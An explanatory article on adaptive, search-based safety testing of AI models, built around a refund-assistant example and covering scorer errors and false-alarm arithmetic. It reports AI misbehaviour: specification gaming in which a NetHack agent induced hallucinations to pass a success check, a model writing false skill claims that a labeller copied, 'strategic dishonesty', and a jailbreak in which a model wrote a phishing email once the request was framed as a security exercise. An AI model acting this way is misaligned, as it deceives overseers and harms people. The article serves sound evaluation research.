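# Adaptive generation of test data for finding safety weaknesses in AI models

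## What adaptive test generation is and which questions it can answer

Adaptive test generation is a way of testing AI models that uses the results of earlier tests to generate new ones. With a fixed test set, testers write all the inputs in advance, run the model on them and count the failures. An adaptive run starts from a similar list, but after each round a program selects the inputs on which the model failed or came close to failing, and writes new inputs similar to them. These new inputs are synthetic, meaning that no user sent them. Testers use this method when failures are rare and each test is slow or expensive.

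Adaptive test generation is older than large language models. Engineers developed much of it to test aircraft and cars, where a failure may occur once in many thousands of simulated trips. Most of their concepts apply to chat assistants with little change.

### The refund assistant

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant built on a language model. The assistant answers customers' messages and can call tools to look up orders and send refunds. The shop's one hard rule is that the assistant must never issue a refund without authorization, meaning an approval recorded in the shop's own system. A customer's claim that somebody approved the refund doesn't count.

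Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaT²*, test agents much like this one, such as an airline agent that changes and cancels bookings under a written policy. Two of their points also apply to the shop: a refund made through a tool may be impossible to reverse, and they assume that faults are rare because the agent follows its policy in most conversations.

The assistant is the *target model*, or target for short. The *generator* is the program or language model that writes new test messages. The *scorer* decides whether a response is a failure, and how bad. For the refund rule it can be a short program that reads the log of tool calls and reports a failure whenever money went out with no matching approval on record. (Vaguer rules need a language model or a person as scorer, and any scorer makes mistakes.)

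The *operating distribution* consists of the messages that customers send and how often they send each one. The *search distribution* consists of the messages that a test run tries and how often it tries each one. The two are the same if the shop tests on a random sample of real messages. An adaptive run deliberately makes them differ, so people easily misread the percentage of failures it produces. Suppose 300 of 1,000 adaptive tests end in a wrongful refund. The *discovered failure rate* is then 30%, but the *failure rate*, meaning the probability of a failure on a message drawn from the operating distribution, could still be one in ten or one in a million. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about their own results with *CART*, a recent system with a separate test writer, target and judge.

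### The loop

A run on the refund assistant goes like this:

1. Collect *seeds*, which are existing test inputs from which the generator will make new ones. Old customer messages will do, and so will cases that a tester wrote by hand.
2. Run the target on each seed in a copy of the shop's system, and reset the copy every time so that each test begins with the same orders and approvals.
3. Score each result. A pass or a fail is enough to start with, but a grade is better: 0 if the assistant declines, 0.5 if it fills in the refund form and then stops to check, 1 if it sends the money.
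4. Select the inputs to build on. Most should have high scores. A few should come from kinds of message that the run has hardly tried, or the whole budget may go into one weakness.
5. Generate new messages around the selected ones, for example by rewording them, changing the amount or adding an earlier exchange.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new messages, and stop when the budget runs out or the tester has an answer.

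The grade in step 3 has to show how close each test came to failing. With a pass-or-fail grade, every test gets the same result until one fails, so the selection step can't choose between them and the search is just random sampling. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat defining this grade as a separate design step. The tester defines a score $c(x)$ that measures how safely the system behaved on input $x$, where any value below a threshold $\epsilon$ counts as a failure, and the search tries to lower the score. For aircraft, the natural score is the distance by which they missed each other, while the shop has to invent a measure like the half-filled form.

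Selection matters because even a modest test plan produces more possible tests than one run can try. In one experiment by Lin and colleagues, 126 statements about the agent's policy and 91 instructions for varying a test gave 11,466 combinations, but one run could try only 400 of them.

### Why a random sample misses rare failures

Suppose that 0.1% of the shop's messages quote a supposed earlier approval, and that the assistant wrongly refunds 20% of those. Suppose also that it makes no other mistakes. The failure rate is

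$$0.001 \times 0.2 = 0.0002,$$

or two wrongful refunds in every 10,000 messages. A shop that receives 100,000 messages a month loses money on about 20 of them.

Now the shop tests the assistant on 1,000 random messages. The expected number of failures is 0.2, and the probability that the assistant passes every test is $0.9998^{1000} \approx 0.82$. About 37% of the time, the sample contains no message that quotes an approval.

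If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the shop can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. With a failure rate $r$, the probability of 1,000 clean results is $(1-r)^{1000}$, which equals 5% when $r$ is about 0.003. A rate of 0.3% would mean 300 wrongful refunds a month. Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that Corso and colleagues give for this situation, is much weaker here, with a limit of about 4.3%. The shop would need roughly 15,000 random messages to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

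Once a run has reached the messages that quote an approval, each test fails with probability 0.2, so 14 tests are enough for a 95% chance of at least one failure. Even if the search took 900 tests to reach those messages, the total would be far below 15,000. Reaching them is the hard part, though, and the search isn't guaranteed to succeed, since a bad generator may never write such a message.

The 20% could mean that one message in five of this kind always works on the assistant, or that each message works on one attempt in five, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. For a sample of separate messages, the calculation is the same either way, but for a search the difference matters. In the second case, a message that can trigger a wrongful refund will fail to do so in three straight attempts about half the time, so one attempt without a wrongful refund doesn't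 show that the message is harmless. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) models failures in this second way, treating each response to the same prompt as a random trial, and finds that failure probabilities vary substantially between prompts even where conventional benchmark scores look similar.

### Three questions

The question "Is the assistant safe?" is too vague to guide a search. Corso and colleagues split it into three tasks. Here, $x$ is a message, $p(x)$ is its probability under the operating distribution, and $f(x)$ is 1 if the assistant fails on $x$ and 0 if it doesn't.

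*Falsification* is the search for any failure at all:

$$\text{find } x \text{ such that } f(x) = 1.$$

*Most-likely-failure analysis* looks for the failure that customers would hit most often:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\, p(x) \quad \text{subject to } f(x) = 1.$$

*Failure probability estimation* adds up all the failures, weighted by how common they are:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[f(x)] = \sum_x p(x)\, f(x).$$

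If the assistant behaves randomly, we replace $f(x)$ with $r(x)$, the probability that it fails on $x$, and the most likely failure is the one with the largest $p(x)\,r(x)$. For free text, it makes more sense for $x$ to represent a kind of message than an exact string, because almost every exact string is extremely rare.

The three tasks can lead a search to different weaknesses. Suppose the assistant has a second weakness: it wrongly refunds 90% of messages that contain a long garbled block of order-system text, but only one customer message in a million looks like that. A search for any failure will favor the garbled block because it works nearly every time, but this weakness contributes only 0.0000009 to the failure rate, against 0.0002 for the quoted approvals. A tester deciding what to fix first therefore needs to find the quoted approvals, even though they work less often.

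What the tester can report also differs. After a successful falsification run, the tester can report a transcript in which the assistant sent money without authorization in response to a particular message. If the rule is that the assistant must never do this, one transcript is enough to show that it breaks the rule, but not how often. After an unsuccessful run, the tester can report only that it tried these messages and found no failures. This is because the shop is testing a black box, a system whose internals it doesn't know or can't fully reason about, and no feasible number of tests can prove that such a system has no failures.

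Most-likely-failure analysis shows which of the failures found to prioritize, namely the one that should reach customers most often. It also gives a lower bound on the failure rate, because that rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failures and can't be smaller than any one of them. If quoted approvals alone account for 0.0002, the true rate is at least 0.0002, and higher if the search missed other failures.

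To compare its losses with what it will accept, the shop needs an estimate of $P_{\text{fail}}$, with its margin of error, that it can multiply by its message volume. $P_{\text{fail}}$ is also the quantity that matters for certification. Estimating it requires the most, because the shop needs a believable $p(x)$ and some way to connect the tests that were run to the messages that customers send.

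The tester has to choose among these before the run starts, because the choice changes what the search optimizes and what it must record. For falsification, the search can minimize the cost $c(x)$ and stop at the first failure. To find likely failures, it can minimize $c(x) - \lambda p(x)$ instead, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favors common inputs. To estimate the failure rate, the tester usually draws tests from a search distribution $q(x)$ and weights each failure by $p(x)/q(x)$, a method called importance sampling. This works only if the tester knows $q(x)$ and if $q(x)$ is above zero for every message that can both occur and cause a failure. When a language model generates tests by repeatedly rewriting the latest failures, $q(x)$ is usually unknown. Without it, the tester can't validly estimate a failure rate from transcripts collected while searching for any failure.

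### Near mid-air collisions

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) is the clearest early example of a search for *likely* failures. It tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a looming collision and advises them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS. The target failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. These are about as rare as the shop's wrongful refunds. On one set of almost six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of 0.00017.

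The method takes control of the dice. A simulator flies an encounter in steps of one second, and at each step a statistical model fitted to radar data normally draws at random how the pilots mean to accelerate, climb and turn. In adaptive stress testing a search algorithm chooses these draws instead, and it collects a reward:

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the encounter ends in a near collision} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

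Here $s$ is the state of the simulation, $x$ the draw, $R_E$ a fixed bonus and $d$ the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure. The sum of the logarithms over the encounter is the logarithm of a product, so it measures how probable the whole sequence of pilot behaviour was. If the gap between $R_E$ and $-d$ is large enough, the search first finds a near collision and then looks for more probable ways of reaching one.

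The algorithm was Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of partly simulated encounters and keeps returning to the branches that have scored highest, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. The researchers had ACAS X only as a compiled program, but the search didn't need access to its internals. It did need to be able to set and replay the simulator's random numbers.

The search ran 2,000 iterations on each of 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near collisions in 18. Lee and colleagues gave ordinary random simulation the same computing time, and it found none at any budget they tried. The 18% is the share of encounters in which the search found a near collision, and it does not estimate how often aircraft nearly collide. In each of the other 82 encounters, either no near collision was reachable or the search failed to reach one, so the result does not show that they are safe.

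The individual failures are more informative than their number. In one, the two aircraft cross in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacts to the first advice, and that pilot, now below, climbs towards the other aircraft. A search over three-aircraft encounters found cases in which all three received identical instructions, a flaw the developers already knew about. But how well a search identifies the most likely failures depends on how accurate $p(x)$ is. Some of the "likely" failures required pilots to swerve abruptly towards each other, and the researchers judged these to be even rarer in reality than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive.

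The same paper describes a differential version of the search, which looks for inputs on which one system fails and another doesn't. Two simulators run side by side on the same random numbers, one with the system under test and one with the baseline. The search gets the bonus for a near collision in the tested system and loses it for one in the baseline. Lee and colleagues kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting encounters, 27,000 in all. With ACAS X under test and TCAS as the baseline, 28 paths ended in a near collision only for ACAS X. With the roles reversed, 39 paths did so only for TCAS.

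The paths aren't independent, since the 28 came from 10 starting encounters and the 39 from 22, so these counts don't show that TCAS is 39% worse. The evidence that ACAS X is safer overall comes from large random simulations, and the differential search agrees with it in direction. The search is more useful for finding where the newer system is weaker, for instance when an aircraft turns and climbs steeply at the same time, which can leave too little time for ACAS X's later alerts to help. Before an update, the shop could likewise search for messages on which the new assistant wrongly gives a refund and the old one doesn't.

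Later work changed the reward or the target. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changed the reward so that the search would seek severe failures as well as likely ones. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search to look for recurring failures in language models. In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) kept the two-part objective and trained one language model to write text that is both probable and likely to draw unsafe text from another. They measured how probable a text is by the probability the target model assigns to it. This favours fluent prompts over gibberish, but it is only a proxy for the operating distribution, because customers may never send some fluent prompts.

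### One fitted model for all three questions

The need to choose a question first would be less pressing if one run could answer all of them. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, built a method that does this for systems with simple inputs. As the tests come in, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted chance of failure for every possible input, along with a measure of how unsure the prediction is. Each round then adds three tests:

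- one where the model is most unsure;
- one near the predicted boundary between safe and failing inputs;
- one drawn from the region where it predicts failure, with common inputs more likely to come up.

The method runs the real system on all three, refits the model and repeats. At the end, it uses failures observed when running the real system to answer the falsification and most-likely-failure questions, and it estimates the failure probability from the fitted model. The model takes so much less computation than the real system that the researchers could evaluate it on a grid of 250,000 points and add up the predicted failures, each weighted by $p(x)$.

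The paper's main case was a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. The inputs were the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and a test failed if the network missed the runway. Of 999 tests, 571 failed. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058, so 999 random tests would be expected to produce about 6 failures. The 57% that the paper calls a "failure rate" is a discovered failure rate, meaning the share of the method's chosen tests that failed. Nobody knows the true failure probability for this network, so the estimate can't be checked against it.

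The toy problems are better evidence because their true answers are known, and one comparison shows that searching only for failures can give a poor estimate of how likely they are. Moss and colleagues gave different versions of the method 90 tests each. When every test went into the predicted failure region, 71% of the tests failed, but the estimate of the failure probability was off by 22%. When every test went where the model was most uncertain, only 4% failed, and the estimate was off by about 4%. With the full method, 30% failed, and the estimate was off by just under 4%.

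The method also works for systems that behave randomly, such as language models. It then calculates its estimate from the failures it observes, after weighting them. On a simulated navigation task with a failure probability of about 0.0004, roughly twice the refund assistant's, about 9% of the method's tests were failures.

These inputs had only one or two dimensions, so to use the method the shop would have to describe each customer's message by a few features, such as the amount, the age of the order and whether the customer quotes an approval. It would have to assume that the assistant's failures depend mostly on those features, and it would need to know how common each combination is. Moss and colleagues stress that the estimated probability depends largely on the operating model the tester supplies. If the shop assumes that one message in a hundred quotes an approval, but the true rate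 is one in a thousand, its estimated failure rate will be ten times too high even with a perfect model of the assistant.

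## Building the scorer and measuring its errors

Every formula above assumes that the tester knows $f(x)$, which is whether the target failed on input $x$. In practice the tester has only the scorer's report. A wrong report affects one data point in a fixed test set, but in an adaptive run it also misdirects the next round of tests, because those tests are chosen using earlier reports.

### Programs, classifiers, judges and people

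For the refund rule, the best scorer is the short program that checks the tool log. It takes almost no compute to run, it gives the same verdict every time, and the assistant's messages to the customer can't change that verdict. But it checks only the condition its author thought of. If it checks for calls to the refund tool, it will miss an assistant that sends the customer a gift card for the same amount.

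*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of AI systems that found unexpected solutions, describes a case of this kind. Researchers trained an agent to reach the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon of the game NetHack. Their program counted a success whenever the Oracle's symbol appeared next to the agent. The agent learned to stay on the first level and eat a monster that causes hallucinations, which make nearby monsters change appearance at random until one looks like the Oracle. The program counted the agent as successful 40% of the time.

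Many rules, such as one against misleading customers about their rights, can't be checked from a log entry. One option is to use a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, such as Llama Guard, which Meta built to mark text as safe or unsafe. A classifier is fast and outputs a probability, which the search can use as a graded score. But it is dependable only on text that resembles its training examples, and an adaptive search keeps producing text unlike them.

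A language-model judge is a general-purpose model with written scoring instructions. The shop can change the scoring rule by editing a paragraph of these instructions, and the judge can read a long conversation together with the tool log. It costs more per test, and its verdict may depend on the wrong part of the input. In another case from Dharna and colleagues, one model wrote programming puzzles and a second model labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that claimed skills the code didn't use, and the labeller copied the claims. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeller only the code. The shop should likewise make sure that its judge sees what the assistant did, not just the assistant's description of it.

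Testers measure all other scorers against labels from people, but people are slow and disagree with each other. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches for prompts that draw unsafe responses from language models. When four of the researchers labelled 100 responses as safe or unsafe, they agreed with each other 83% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with them 81% of the time and Llama Guard 78%. The question of whether a response is safe is so vague that it's hard to say what 95% agreement between a judge and human labellers would mean.

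### Grades and comparisons

A search needs grades, not just passes and fails, so the tester has to decide where on the scale failure begins. Published scales differ on this. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades responses to harmful requests from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counts 4 and above as failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also uses five levels but counts failures from 3, which is partial compliance with caveats. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5 and counts anything above 0 as unsafe. A vague, half-helpful answer can therefore be a failure in *A Coin Flip for Safety* and *ARES* but not in *ADVERSA*.

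Ambiguous answers are common enough to matter. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two researchers labelled 240 responses as safe, harmful or ambiguous. After they settled their disagreements, 108 (45%) were still ambiguous. That share isn't typical, because they had deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges disagreed. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times and Llama Guard 102 times.

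The shop can avoid some of this by using the grade only to choose seeds. A half-filled refund form then makes a good seed, but only money sent without approval counts as a failure. Noise in the low grades can still do harm. Owiredu-Ashley ran three judges side by side, and they disagreed mostly over whether a response was a 1 (a flat refusal) or a 2 (a refusal that acknowledges the topic). These disagreements don't change the count of failures, but early in a run nearly every response scores 1 or 2, so a selection step that prefers 2s chooses seeds largely on noise.

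A judge can compare two responses and say which is worse, rather than grade each one separately. Samvelyan and colleagues prefer comparison because language models agree with people more often when they compare responses than when they grade them singly, and because a comparison can still detect improvement after a search has reached the top of a fixed scale. Judges tend to be swayed by the order of the two responses, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and took a majority vote, which multiplies the number of judge calls.

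A comparison doesn't show whether either response is a failure. One response wins even if both are polite refusals, so the tester needs a separate pass-or-fail scorer to count failures. Comparisons can be gamed too. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) mentions earlier work in which models that gave the same output to every question won surprisingly many comparisons.

### False alarms when failures are rare

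Suppose the shop runs 10,000 tests, of which 100 are real failures. Its scorer catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the safe responses.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe responses | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The *precision*, the share of flags that are real failures, is 90/585, or about 15%. The discovered failure rate is 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate of 1%.

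Overall accuracy hides the problem, because this scorer is right on 9,495 of the 10,000 tests, or about 95%, but a scorer that never flags anything would be right on 99%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that a judge that checks answers likewise looks accurate if it accepts nearly everything and the target is usually correct.

To reach 90% precision, the scorer could produce only 10 false alarms alongside the 90 real failures it catches. Ten out of 9,900 safe responses is a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, one-fiftieth of the scorer's 5%. Catching all 100 failures at the same 5% false-alarm rate would raise precision only to 17%. A 1% failure rate is also high compared with the refund assistant's two failures per 10,000 messages. At that rate, the same scorer would produce about 500 false alarms for every two real failures.

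In an adaptive run, these flagged messages become seeds, and the share that are mistakes, already 85%, can rise in the next round. Suppose the shop uses a judge that reads only the assistant's replies and often marks "I've noted your refund request" as a refund. The generator writes ten variants of each of the 585 flagged messages. If variants of a false alarm cause the same mistake half the time, and variants of a real failure cause another failure 20% of the time, as the quoted approvals did, the second round yields about 2,500 false alarms and 160 correctly flagged failures. Precision falls from 15% to 6%. This can happen because the search favors whatever gets flagged most reliably, and a judge's mistakes may be easier to reproduce than a target's failures.

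A person could read all 585 flagged cases before any of them became seeds. This would take 6% as many labels as scoring every test by hand and would remove the false alarms, but it would not find the 10 failures that the scorer missed. Those are much harder to find, since a random sample of 1,000 unflagged cases would contain only about one.

### Calibrating against human labels

To calibrate a scorer, people label a set of responses, and the tester compares the scorer's verdicts with theirs. The tester needs two numbers from this: the *sensitivity* $s$, which is the share of real failures that the scorer flags, and the false-alarm rate $a$, which is the share of safe responses that it flags. If $t$ is the share of tests that really failed, the discovered failure rate $d$ is on average

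$$d = s\,t + a\,(1-t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{d-a}{s-a}.$$

With the numbers above, $(0.0585-0.05)/(0.90-0.05) = 0.01$, which is the true 1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Epidemiologists have used it since the 1970s for imperfect medical tests. It corrects for the scorer's mistakes but not for how the tests were chosen, so in an adaptive run $t$ still isn't the model's failure rate in actual use.

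The correction is only as good as the estimates of $s$ and $a$. If people label $m_1$ real failures and $m_0$ safe responses, and the scorer judges $n$ tests, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s-a)^2}\left[\frac{d(1-d)}{n} + (1-t)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_0} + t^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

Suppose the shop labels 1,000 safe responses and some failures. The 95% interval extends about 1.7 percentage points on either side of its 1% estimate, so it includes zero. Running more tests shrinks only the first term in the brackets. Even with unlimited tests, the margin would be about 1.6 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from not knowing the false-alarm rate exactly.

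The shop would do better to have people label 1,000 randomly chosen tests and ignore the judge. The margin would then be about 0.6 points, assuming the people make no mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues similarly tested seven current language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The corrected estimate did not have a lower variance than human labels alone for any of the seven, although on an easier benchmark even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. They also give a rule for dividing the labels between the two kinds of response, which for the shop comes to about 11 safe responses for each failure.

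A single agreement figure isn't enough to describe a scorer's errors. *SynChain* (2026) tests agents that operate computers, using a judge that reads the execution logs, and its audit of the judge is well designed. The researchers sampled 100 runs across different settings without regard to the outcome. Human reviewers saw the task, the log and the files the agent produced, but not the judge's verdict. They agreed with the judge on 96 runs, and all four disagreements were false alarms by the judge. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce (0 for none, 1 for perfect), was 0.911.

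Together, 96% agreement and a kappa of 0.911 imply that either about 36 or about 68 of the 100 runs were safe. Four false alarms among those safe runs is a rate of 11% or 6%, higher than the 5% that swamped the shop's run. The judge is fine for *SynChain*, where successful attacks are common, but it would be unreliable in a search for something that happens once in a thousand tests.

The correction also assumes that $s$ and $a$ are the same during the run as they were during calibration. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that failures may be more or less common in the calibration set than in the run without biasing the result, which isn't true of several rival methods. But how often the judge flags safe responses, and how often it flags failures, must stay constant. An adaptive search undermines this assumption because it looks for responses with high scores, which include the safe responses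 that the judge is most likely to flag. The shop therefore needs new labels for responses from the later rounds.

### How a search fooled its own scorer

This happened to the first version of Rainbow Teaming. The system keeps an archive of prompts sorted by topic and style, rewrites them, and replaces an old prompt when a new one scores better. At first, the score was the probability a classifier gave that the target's response was unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the rewriting produced prompts so unlike ordinary text that they confused both the target and the classifier. The classifier began to mark safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled up with prompts that didn't work.

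The target didn't do this. It was a fixed model that answered each prompt as it came and had no access to the scores. The search exploited the scorer, simply by keeping whatever scored highest, including the prompts whose high scores were errors. (A target can distort its own score, for example through strategic dishonesty, in which it answers a harmful request with text that looks harmful but is deliberately useless. Nothing in Samvelyan's account requires that.)

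The team replaced the classifier's score with a judge that compares the responses to the new and old prompts. They instructed the judge to consider the responses and ignore the prompts. Samvelyan calls this version more resistant to the problem.

Samvelyan and colleagues also compared the two approaches on a small Llama 2 model, with one version using Llama Guard's probability as the score and the other using the comparison judge. The Llama Guard version had more successes than the other by Llama Guard's count but fewer by GPT-4's, as one would expect if the search had learned Llama Guard's weaknesses. It also soon reached the maximum score of 1.0 and rarely updated its archive after that. The version with the comparison judge kept replacing prompts even after its archive was full of successful ones. But its prompts could also have been drifting towards whatever that judge favours, so GPT-4's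 count is better evidence, because neither version used GPT-4 to choose prompts.

### Judges on the outputs of attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* examines how common such errors are. Testers usually validate a judge on ordinary harmful and harmless responses and then use it on the outputs of attacks, which can be garbled or oddly phrased. The study looks at three changes between validation and use: a new attack, a new target model and a new kind of harmful request.

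The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and ran five attacks on four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The attacks ranged from sending the plain request repeatedly to methods that use a judge's score to improve the prompt. A first judge, StrongREJECT, scored every output, and people labelled only the ones it had flagged. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these and hired people, who had to pass a short quiz, to label another 4,272. The researchers checked 90 of the hired workers' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

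People judged 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses to be harmful. This 22% precision is fairly close to the 15% in the refund example.

The team then gave four other judges 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges did little better. With plain requests, the HarmBench project's own classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Moving the threshold for calling a response harmful didn't help. On Llama's outputs, a judge called JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

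"Coin flip" overstates how unreliable the judges are in ordinary use. One judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless response in the set as harmful, so the set left out the plain refusals, which are easy to score and make up most of a normal run. A judge could score all of those refusals correctly and still do no better than chance on this set. The study also provides evidence about false alarms but almost none about harmful responses that the first judge missed. Its judges were specialized safety models, so the results may not apply to the strongest general-purpose models.

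But an adaptive search looks for high-scoring responses, so it will collect these hard cases. The study also found that people's ratings of harm didn't rise as the attacks went on optimizing. Averaging several judges' scores didn't solve the problem, because the judges often made the same mistakes, and on some requests they were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

Repeated attempts make false alarms more damaging. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the responses. If the judge's errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes a false success practically certain over 10,000 attempts, even against a target that never fails. In one of the study's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied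 each attack's rate by the share of its flags that people had confirmed.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. At 22% precision, ten independent flags would include at least one real failure 91% of the time. But flags on the same request aren't independent if judges reliably get that request wrong. The researchers also offer a subset of 41 requests on which the judges averaged 70% accuracy, up from under 60%. Using this subset makes the measurements more trustworthy, but it means not testing for the harms that are hardest to recognize.

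### Testing the scorer together with the target

The ARES system tests the scorer as well as the target model. The scorer is a *reward model*, which grades a language model's responses during training so that training can favor the better ones. If the reward model gives high grades to harmful text, training may teach the target to produce it.

For each test, a language model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a prompt, then writes one harmful and one safe response to it. The target also answers the prompt, and a judge grades its answer. The reward model grades the two prepared responses. If it gives the harmful one a high grade, it has made a mistake, even if the target would never have written that response. Liang and colleagues sort the failures by whether the reward model, the target or both failed. Combinations that expose failures get more weight in later rounds.

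The researchers first retrain the reward model on the cases it graded wrongly. They then train the target using grades from the repaired reward model. If they trained the target first, it would learn from a scorer with known faults.

The target was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In the first round, 63.5% of tests exposed a failure, compared with 4.3% in a second round after the repair. On HarmBench, the share of fully safe responses rose from 75% to 95%, while wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose from 7% to 10%. Repairing the reward model seems to have contributed to the safety gain. The HarmBench figure was 91% with 2,000 samples and both repairs, but 86% when the researchers trained only the target, using 3,000 prompts and the unrepaired reward model.

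All these figures depend on the judge. Three security researchers checked it on 100 responses and agreed with all of its "safe" verdicts and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. A second language model agreed with it 97% to 98% of the time, but this is weaker evidence because the two models can make the same mistakes. The human check took place in the first round, when failures were common. False alarms should make up a larger share of the flags once real failures are rare, by the same arithmetic as before, so an unknown part of the remaining 4.3% may be false alarms. Liang and colleagues describe many of those cases as ambiguous.

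The same idea works for the shop without retraining. Before a run, someone can write a few dozen transcripts in which money plainly goes out without approval and a few dozen suspicious-looking ones in which it doesn't, then check how the scorer grades them. The written failures also make up for the shortage of real ones when measuring sensitivity.

### Hiding the scores from the generator

ADVERSA instead hides the judges' scores from the attacker, so the attacker can't adapt to them. The attacker, a language model trained to attack other models, holds a conversation of up to ten rounds with the target and sees only the target's replies. The CART system also uses separate models for writing and judging. In ADVERSA, three judges grade each reply independently, and a reply counts as a failure if at least two of them give it a 4 or higher.

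Owiredu-Ashley tried five harmful requests on each of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The same three models judged every conversation, so one judge was always grading its own model's replies. The target model failed in four of the 15 conversations. Three of the failures came in the first round, before the attacker had seen any reply to adapt to. Adapting to the replies worked in one of the other 12 conversations, where GPT-5.2 refused to write a phishing email but complied after the attacker presented the request as a security-awareness exercise.

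The experiment can't show how much an attacker loses by not seeing scores, because it ran only one conversation per request and target and had no comparison group that saw them. No human checked the judges' verdicts. All three judges agreed on each of the four failures, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that unanimity can be weak evidence. The scores also had some influence on the conversations, since each one stopped as soon as the judges declared a failure, and ten rounds gave them ten chances to declare one wrongly.

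Hiding scores from the generator also isn't enough if the program still selects seeds by score. In Rainbow Teaming, the model that rewrote prompts received an old prompt and the topic and style for the new one, but no scores. The search still found the classifier's weaknesses because the program kept the high-scoring prompts and discarded the rest. To remove the pressure toward those weaknesses completely, the tester would have to stop selecting by score.

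For the shop, that would mean giving up most of the benefit of an adaptive search. Without feedback, the search becomes random sampling. A generator that reads the assistant's replies does better than that when the replies are informative, such as "Let me check that approval." But if the assistant fills in half the refund form and then sends a standard refusal, only the tool log shows the near miss, and a generator that sees only the replies will abandon a promising message.

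## Making new tests from earlier failures

After the scorer marks some tests as failures, the tester creates new inputs close to them for the next round. The tester has to decide how many new tests to base on each failure, and how to change a failing input while keeping whatever made it fail. Two short formulas are enough for numerical inputs, but a language model has to make the changes to text, and it often writes tests that are repetitive, wrong or unlike anything a user would send.

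### Interpolating between numerical examples

Haibo He and colleagues published ADASYN (Adaptive Synthetic Sampling) in 2008 as a method for generating training data, not tests. A card fraud classifier may be trained on a thousand legitimate payments for every fraudulent one, so it learns little about fraud. ADASYN adds synthetic fraud cases to the training data, mostly where fraud is hardest to distinguish from legitimate payments.

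To find those places, the program looks up the $K$ nearest neighbours of each rare example $x_i$ and counts how many belong to the common class. If the count is $\Delta_i$, the difficulty of $x_i$ is $r_i = \Delta_i / K$. (R Documentation's *Adaptive Synthetic Sampling*, the manual page for one implementation, sets $K$ to 5 by default.) If the program creates $G$ new points in total, the number that go to $x_i$ is

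$$g_i = G\,\frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}.$$

Each new point is then

$$s = x_i + \lambda\,(x_z - x_i),$$

where $x_z$ is a random rare example among the neighbours of $x_i$, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The new point lies somewhere on the straight line between two known rare examples. An older method called SMOTE uses the same second formula, which MathWorks' *ADASYN (improves class balance, extension of SMOTE)* describes as linear interpolation, but SMOTE doesn't favour the difficult examples.

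Suppose the shop describes each test by the amount and age of the order, and treats wrongful refunds as the rare class. Four of failure A's five nearest neighbours are safe, so its difficulty is 0.8. One of failure B's five is safe, so its difficulty is 0.2. Every other failure has only failures as nearest neighbours, so its difficulty is 0. A therefore gets eight of the ten new points and B gets two. If A is a \$40 order from 10 days ago and its failing neighbour is a \$60 order from 20 days ago, then $\lambda = 0.3$ gives a \$46 order from 13 days ago.

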